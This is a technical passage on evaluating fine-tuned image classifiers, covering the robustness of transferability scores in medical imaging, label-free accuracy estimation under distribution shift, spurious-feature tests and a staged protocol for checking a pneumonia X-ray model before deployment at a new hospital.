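Claßen, Sourget and colleagues varied the target data itself in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (August 2026). They tested seven scores on eight medical tasks, including breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and retinal scans. Each task had 12 candidate ResNet-18 source models, one pretrained on ImageNet and 11 on medical images. They computed the scores on all the training data and on random subsets of 5% to 75% of it, five of each size. They also fully fine-tuned every candidate, once with settings chosen for accuracy and once with settings chosen for AUC, which is less sensitive to class imbalance.

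Agreement between the scores and the fine-tuning results was low on all eight tasks, even with all the training data and with either measure of performance. The scores' rankings also varied between small samples of the same dataset. Across five samples of the breast ultrasound data, each containing 5% of the data (about 27 images), LogME ranked the source model trained on blood cells first four times and last once. LEEP was the most stable score on small datasets, but it ranked one of the models trained on abdominal scans anywhere from first to fifth.

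Part of the problem was that the fine-tuning results were also unstable. After fine-tuning on all the breast ultrasound data, the source model trained on colon tissue tied for second place by accuracy but came eleventh by AUC. The breast test set has only 156 images, and the accuracy gap between first and second place was about four images. On the blood cell task, every candidate had an AUC above 0.99, so there was almost no difference to rank them by.

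Claßen and colleagues conclude that the scores fail because of the medical domain, not the performance measure. Their evidence better supports ruling out the performance measure than blaming the medical domain. All of their candidates had the same architecture, and many performed about equally well. The surgical study, also in a medical domain, found high agreement when the candidates differed widely and low agreement when they were similar. A lack of variety among the candidates could therefore explain much of Claßen and colleagues' result.

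Always choosing the ImageNet model would have done fairly well on these tasks. With all the training data, it was the most accurate on four of the eight. In two experiments with 5% of the data, it was the most accurate on six tasks in one and five in the other. Choosing at random among the 12 candidates would find the best one on fewer than one of the eight tasks on average. The rule also had clear failures. For example, the ImageNet model came tenth on one of the abdominal scan tasks with all the data.

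### From a shortlist to a pilot

The survey of transferability by Wang and colleagues likewise finds little consensus on the most reliable score. The evidence supports using scores to discard clearly unsuitable models, but not to choose among similar ones. A developer can check how stable a shortlist is by computing the score on several random samples of the target data. If a model moves from first to last between samples, its rank on the full dataset is not very reliable.

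The shortlist should also include the models that a simple rule would choose, such as the largest network that fits the computing budget or a standard ImageNet model. If the score doesn't choose better models than such a rule on similar earlier tasks, computing it adds nothing. Singh and colleagues recommend comparing models from different families with similar computing costs, so that the result doesn't just reflect model size.

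The developer then fine-tunes the finalists, preferably on all the available labels and with more than one random seed. A pilot on a small part of the data takes less compute but can favour the wrong model. Claßen and colleagues ran two experiments on retinal scans with 5% of the data, which is still almost 4,900 images. The ImageNet model ranked second by accuracy in the first experiment and first in the second, while the colon tissue model ranked sixth and fourth. With all the data, the colon tissue model came first and the ImageNet model ninth.

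The pilot should also include a model trained from scratch, because transferability scores only rank source models against one another and do not detect negative transfer. Claßen and colleagues note that networks trained only on the abdominal scans did slightly better on those tasks than all of their fine-tuned models, although the training setups differed.

These studies all judged the scores by performance on the target task's own test data, so their results don't show whether any score predicts out-of-distribution accuracy. A score that perfectly predicted in-distribution performance could still miss large differences under a shift, like those between Poyrazer and colleagues' three retinal encoders on the photographs from France.

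## Testing a fine-tuned model before deployment

A transferability score helps developers choose a source model, but they still need to know how accurate the fine-tuned model will be on deployment data. Inputs are usually easier to get than labels. For example, a hospital may be able to export thousands of X-rays long before its radiologists could label them. Several methods therefore try to estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs alone.

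### Thresholded confidence

A model's confidence in a prediction is the probability it gives to the predicted class. Average confidence would be a good estimate of accuracy if the two matched, but under a distribution shift they often don't. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, therefore use confidence only to sort the inputs:

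1. Compute the model's confidence on labelled validation examples from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of examples below it equals the model's error rate.
3. Estimate deployment accuracy as the share of unlabelled deployment inputs above that threshold.

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 validation images correctly. The confidence threshold is then set so that 100 of the 1,000 images, the same number as the errors, score below it, say at 0.62. If 180 of 1,000 deployment images score below 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 82%. The method only requires the number of low-scoring images to match the number of errors, both on the validation set and after the shift. The low-scoring images need not be the ones the model got wrong.

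Garg and colleagues also tried negative entropy, Σ p ln p, as the score, which uses the probabilities of all classes. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy after they rescaled the models' outputs to make confidence more accurate on the validation data.

| Shift | Average confidence | Agreement of two training runs | Thresholded negative entropy |
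|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living-17, familiar kinds of animal | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, unfamiliar kinds of animal | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

Thresholding was the most accurate method in all four rows, but its error on unfamiliar animals is too large for many decisions. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, thresholding worked equally well with and without pretraining.

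No method can estimate a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled deployment data under every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the labelled data and the unlabelled deployment inputs determine the accuracy only if they also determine P(Y | X) in deployment. For example, suppose a classifier's only input is a blood test that is positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. Half of the patients in the fine-tuning data are sick, so 60% test positive and following the test is right 80% of the time. In the unlabelled deployment data, 36% test positive, which either a label shift or a covariate shift could explain. If it is a label shift, the test's positive rates among sick and healthy patients stay the same, so 10% of the patients are sick and the accuracy is 72%. If it is a covariate shift, a positive result still means a 75% chance of disease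 and a negative one an 87.5% chance of health, so the accuracy is 83%.

### Agreement between models

Two models agree on an input if they make the same prediction, and no label is needed to check this. As earlier experiments found, out-of-distribution accuracy often lies on a straight line when plotted against in-distribution accuracy. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that when it does, the agreement between pairs of neural networks follows nearly the same line. Their method uses this to find the line without deployment labels:

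1. Collect several models for the task and measure each one's accuracy on labelled validation data.
2. For each pair of models, measure agreement on the validation inputs and on the unlabelled deployment inputs.
3. Convert the agreement rates to probit values and fit a line through them.
4. If the points lie close to the line, use it to convert each model's validation accuracy into an estimate for deployment.

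With only two pairs of models, for example, agreement might fall from 88% in validation to 78% in deployment for one pair and from 94% to 87% for the other. On a probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.93 and an intercept of −0.32. A model with 92% validation accuracy (a probit value of 1.41) then has an expected probit value of 0.99 in deployment, or about 84% accuracy. A refined version of the method also uses each model's agreement with the others and needs at least three models.

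The next table compares this refined version with thresholded confidence. R² is the share of variance in out-of-distribution accuracy that the line explains, and the last two columns give the average error in percentage points.

| Test data | R² | Agreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another re-collection of CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
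| Satellite images (FMoW) | 0.998 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals (Camelyon17) | 0.263 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Wildlife cameras at other locations (iWildCam) | 0.738 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

The paper's text reports an error of no more than 2% where the line holds, but the errors in the first two rows are larger. The method is more useful for showing, without labels, when its estimate is doubtful. Developers could have seen this on the tissue slides and the wildlife photographs, where agreement did not follow a clear line either.

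Estimating accuracy from the agreement between models requires extra care when they are fine-tuned from the same source weights, because they may make the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared three ways of producing varied models from one source model: using different random heads, reordering the data, and training on different subsets of it. Only random heads reliably gave agreement the same linear trend as accuracy. With the other two methods, the models agreed too often under the shift, which makes the accuracy estimate too high. For linear probes on CLIP tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the estimate's error relative to true accuracy was 15% with random heads, 37% with reordered data and 36% with subsets. A developer who fine-tunes with several seeds but the same initial head could therefore overestimate accuracy.

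### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer approach that combines the tested model's outputs with CLIP's, after rescaling CLIP's to a similar level of confidence. The method scores each input by how well the tested model's output matches the combination, then uses a threshold to turn the scores into an accuracy estimate, as before.

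Across 18 test conditions, the method's average error was 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the best earlier method and about 8.5 for thresholded confidence. A variant that used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, at a fixed scale had an average error of 5.7 points, the lowest in the paper. The CLIP version's average error ranged from 2.1 points on natural shifts of CIFAR-10 to 12.4 on handwritten digits. When Li and colleagues replaced the second model's outputs with random ones, the average error rose only to 8.1, so much of the method's performance doesn't depend on the second model's predictions.

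*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) learns which regions of logit space tend to contain correct predictions, where logits are the numbers that a network converts into probabilities. On one shift in Amazon reviews, its estimation error was 1.0 point, compared with 5.9 for thresholded confidence. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its error was at least 4.2 points, compared with 2.3. A developer therefore can't assume that the newest estimator will be the best for a particular shift.

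### An estimate of 90% when true accuracy is 10%

No accuracy estimate based only on a model's outputs can detect the failure of the earlier classifier that relies only on the background. When the correlation reverses, the classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 10%, but half of the photographs still show indoor scenes. If the rooms and gardens look the same as before, the classifier predicts "cat" and "dog" as often as before and with the same confidence, so thresholded confidence still gives an estimate of 90%.

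If the model also uses the animal, thresholded confidence can estimate accuracy correctly as a spurious correlation changes. Garg and colleagues prove this for a simple linear model where the intended feature always identifies the class. Suppose the animal and background conflict in 10% of the validation photographs, and the model is wrong on 40% of these and on no others. Its error is 4%. The conflict also lowers its confidence, so the 4% of photographs below the threshold are all conflicting ones. If conflicts rise to 90% in deployment, both the error and the share below the threshold rise to 36%. The proof requires the model to give the intended feature some weight, so it doesn't cover a model that uses only the background. The method can also overestimate accuracy if the intended feature becomes weaker in deployment, for instance because the animals are harder to make out.

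Comparing the model's predictions with those of a second model that relies on a different feature can expose the reversal. The earlier classifier that uses the animal's shape, for example, is right 85% of the time in every group. If the two classifiers err independently within each class, they agree on 0.9 · 0.85 + 0.1 · 0.15 = 78% of the fine-tuning photographs. After the reversal, they agree on 0.1 · 0.85 + 0.9 · 0.15 = 22%. That drop would be easy to notice, but it would not show which classifier had failed.

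A combined accuracy estimate like the one by Li and colleagues would still be too high here. If the lowest scores go to the 22% of validation photographs on which the two classifiers disagree, a threshold set to match the 10% validation error rate marks 10/22 of them as errors. In deployment, the classifiers disagree on 78% of photographs, so the same fraction gives an estimated error of 35%, when the true error is 90%. If the second model also relies on backgrounds, as CLIP partly does, this warning may be weaker or absent.

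### When a better test score predicts a worse result

The straight-line relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can disappear or reverse when models differ in how much they rely on a spurious feature. Suppose a model uses the background for a randomly chosen share r of the photographs and the animal's shape for the rest. Its accuracy is 85 + 5r percent before the reversal and 85 − 75r percent after it. As r goes from 0 to 1, in-distribution accuracy rises from 85% to 90% and out-of-distribution accuracy falls from 85% to 10%. If some models are also better at recognising shapes, which helps in both settings, the points scatter. This could produce a weak relation like the one on the tissue slides, though Baek and colleagues did not test for this.

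A pooled test set can hide a reversed relation. In this made-up example, 10% of the in-distribution test photographs and 20% of the shifted ones show an animal against an unusual background:

| Model | Usual backgrounds | Unusual backgrounds | In-distribution test | Pooled shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 78.0% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 90% | 50% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| 3 | 98% | 35% | 91.7% | 85.4% |

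In the pooled results, models with higher in-distribution accuracy are also more accurate on the shifted test, so a developer would choose model 3. But the ranking reverses on photographs with unusual backgrounds. The pooled trend comes from photographs with usual backgrounds, which still make up 80% of the shifted test.

### Accuracy by group and by hospital

Labels remove most of this ambiguity, but accuracy by group is often uncertain because some groups have few examples. For an accuracy p measured on n independent examples, the approximate 95% interval is:

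p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model is 90% accurate on a group of 100 test examples, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 · √(0.9 · 0.1/100) = 0.059, or about 6 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 385 examples. Several X-rays of one patient provide less information than the same number from different patients, because a model is likely to make the same mistake on all of them.

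Rare conditions require even larger test samples. If 1.2% of X-rays show pneumonia, as in the NIH data, a random sample needs about 8,300 X-rays to include 100 cases. When a developer tests many groups, the lowest measured accuracy also tends to be below that group's true accuracy. For example, if true accuracy is 90% in each of eight groups and each group has 100 examples, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 86% on average, purely by chance. The developer may therefore need a second sample from a group with a poor result before drawing a conclusion.

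The developer fine-tunes the model on data from all but one hospital, tests it on the hospital left out, and repeats this for each hospital. This can expose differences between hospitals that nobody thought to label, such as how technicians position patients.

For estimating average accuracy across hospitals, the number of hospitals tested matters more than the number of patients. If held-out accuracies at four hospitals are 88%, 86%, 90% and 71%, the average is about 84%, but a rough 95% interval for the average over similar hospitals extends 14 points either side. Testing more patients at the same four hospitals would barely narrow the interval.

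A held-out hospital may not be new to the model if its images were in the source data. Testing on a held-out hospital can also miss a shortcut that every hospital shares, such as the link DeGrave and colleagues described between COVID-19 and the direction of the X-ray.

### Changing one feature at a time

An intervention changes a suspected feature and keeps everything else fixed, so it can show that the feature affects the predictions. The overlay experiments on ImageNet models did this by adding yellow squares and tennis balls to images. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) presents a more realistic version for tissue slides. Its software estimates how much of each pixel's colour comes from each of the two standard stains, then recombines the stains with the colours or intensities measured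 under other laboratory conditions, without changing the shape of the tissue.

They applied four such changes to slides from 738 patients with bowel cancer and tested 306 models that predict a DNA-repair defect in the tumour. The gap between a model's best and worst AUC across the original and altered slides ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. More accurate models were only slightly more stable (the correlation between AUC and this gap was −0.28), so choosing a model by accuracy would not reliably select a robust one.

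A test that applies the same change to every slide can miss a shortcut if developers look only at the AUC. A model that treats pale staining as evidence for one diagnosis might raise all its scores by similar amounts when every slide is made paler. The ranking of patients, and with it the AUC, would hardly change, but many patients could cross the threshold for a positive result. Developers should therefore also count how many predictions change.

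Another way to test a model is to remove the feature it is meant to use. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) trained classifiers on clinical recordings after cutting out all detected speech. The scores below are F1 scores, weighted by class size, for classifiers that used features from the pretrained speech encoder wav2vec 2.0.

| Dataset and task | Full recording | Non-speech parts only |
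|---|---|---|
| TORGO, impaired speech | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ, depression | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz, Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS, place of recording | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The most convincing result is that background sound identified the place of recording. The diagnostic results are weaker. TORGO has only 15 speakers, so a test set containing a fifth of them has about three. About 76% of the DAIC-WOZ participants were not depressed, so a classifier that labelled everyone "not depressed" would have a weighted F1 of about 0.66, not far below either score in the table.

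Jouaiti and Ma trained a new classifier on the silent parts, so their test shows what information the recordings contain. A classifier trained on full recordings might not use that information. A developer could check by keeping the trained model fixed and removing the information from its inputs. Jouaiti and Ma cite a study of this kind, in which covering the lungs on X-rays did not affect the performance of some COVID-19 models fine-tuned from ImageNet. But an X-ray with covered lungs is unlike anything in the training data, so covering an irrelevant area of the same size is a useful control.

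### Probing for unwanted information

A developer may not know which features to change. Probes offer a way to look for suspects by testing whether the encoder's features reveal a property such as the patient's sex or the hospital. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, present a software package with more than 20 tests for such information. It looks for cases where:

I(E; A | Y) > 0

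E stands for the features, A for the property and Y for the diagnosis. I is the conditional mutual information, which is above zero if the features contain information about the property that the diagnosis does not.

The individual tests were unreliable. Three of the 12 gave false alarms every time on artificial features that contained no information about the property. Requiring at least seven tests to agree removed the false alarms, but it also meant missing weak signals. When the property shifted some features by 0.2 standard deviations, only five tests detected it.

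On chest X-rays, linear probes could recover sex from the features but not race. Other tests did flag race, so Cajas and colleagues warn against relying on linear probes alone. Their evidence on race is weak in MIMIC-CXR, one of the two datasets. Five of 13 tests flagged race there, but three of those five always raise an alarm. Judging by the pattern across the clinical data, one of the other two was probably a frequency-based test that also flagged every artificial dataset with 512 features.

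Cajas and colleagues acknowledge that a property in the features need not affect the predictions. The earlier experiment with Cramér's V tested for that effect more directly. Probes are better suited to identifying properties that might affect predictions, which intervention tests can then check.

### An order of tests for one hospital model

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a pretrained encoder to detect pneumonia, using X-rays from hospitals A, B and C, and hospital D wants to use the resulting model. The studies above support the individual tests below, but the order of the tests and their numerical limits are matters of judgement, and a hospital with different risks could reasonably choose others.

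1. Set the limits before seeing any results. The hospital names the groups that matter, such as men, women and patients X-rayed in bed. It requires the model to detect at least 80% of pneumonia cases in each group and sets a similar limit on false alarms.
2. Audit the source model. Probe its features for the hospital, sex and race, and add text or markers to X-rays to see how much the features change.
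3. Fine-tune without each of hospitals A, B and C in turn, and measure accuracy by group at the missing one.
4. Alter the suspected features in held-out X-rays while keeping the model fixed, with irrelevant changes as a control.
5. Collect unlabelled X-rays from hospital D. Train a classifier to separate them from the fine-tuning images, and estimate accuracy with thresholded confidence and agreement. A low estimate is a reason to investigate, but a high one is no reason to skip the next step.
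6. Have radiologists label a sample from hospital D with at least 100 pneumonia cases, and as many patients without pneumonia, in each group.
7. Run the model on new patients without showing its results to clinicians. If it still meets the limits, begin a monitored trial.

Failing the sixth step is the clearest reason not to deploy the model. The model fails if, in any named group, the 95% interval for the share of cases detected extends below 80%. If it detects 90 of 100 cases, the interval is about 84% to 96% and it passes. If it detects 85, the interval is about 78% to 92% and it fails, even if its average over all groups is high. The hospital could label more cases to settle the question, but should decide in advance how many.

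From the third step on, a baseline with the same architecture, trained from scratch on the same X-rays, should go through every test too. The comparison helps to find the cause of a failure:

| Result at hospital D | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pretrained model fails | Inherited bias or damaged features | Test a linear probe, then another source model |
| Both fail in the same group | A correlation in the fine-tuning data, or too few examples | Collect or rebalance data for that group |
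| Both pass, but the baseline is more accurate | Negative transfer | Use the baseline |
| Both pass, and the pretrained model is more accurate | Useful source features | Continue to the trial |

These explanations are only starting points, since two models can fail on the same group for different reasons. A baseline trained on a small dataset may also be so inaccurate that it fails on every group, and then the comparison provides little information about the source model.

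During the trial, radiologists need to check a random sample of the patients the model did not flag, because otherwise nobody would find the cases it missed. The hospital should also work out how quickly it could notice a drop in the detection rate. If it confirms 25 pneumonia cases a week, a fall from 90% to 60% would probably be obvious within a week or two. A fall from 90% to 85% would take about 315 cases, or three months, to detect with 80% probability.
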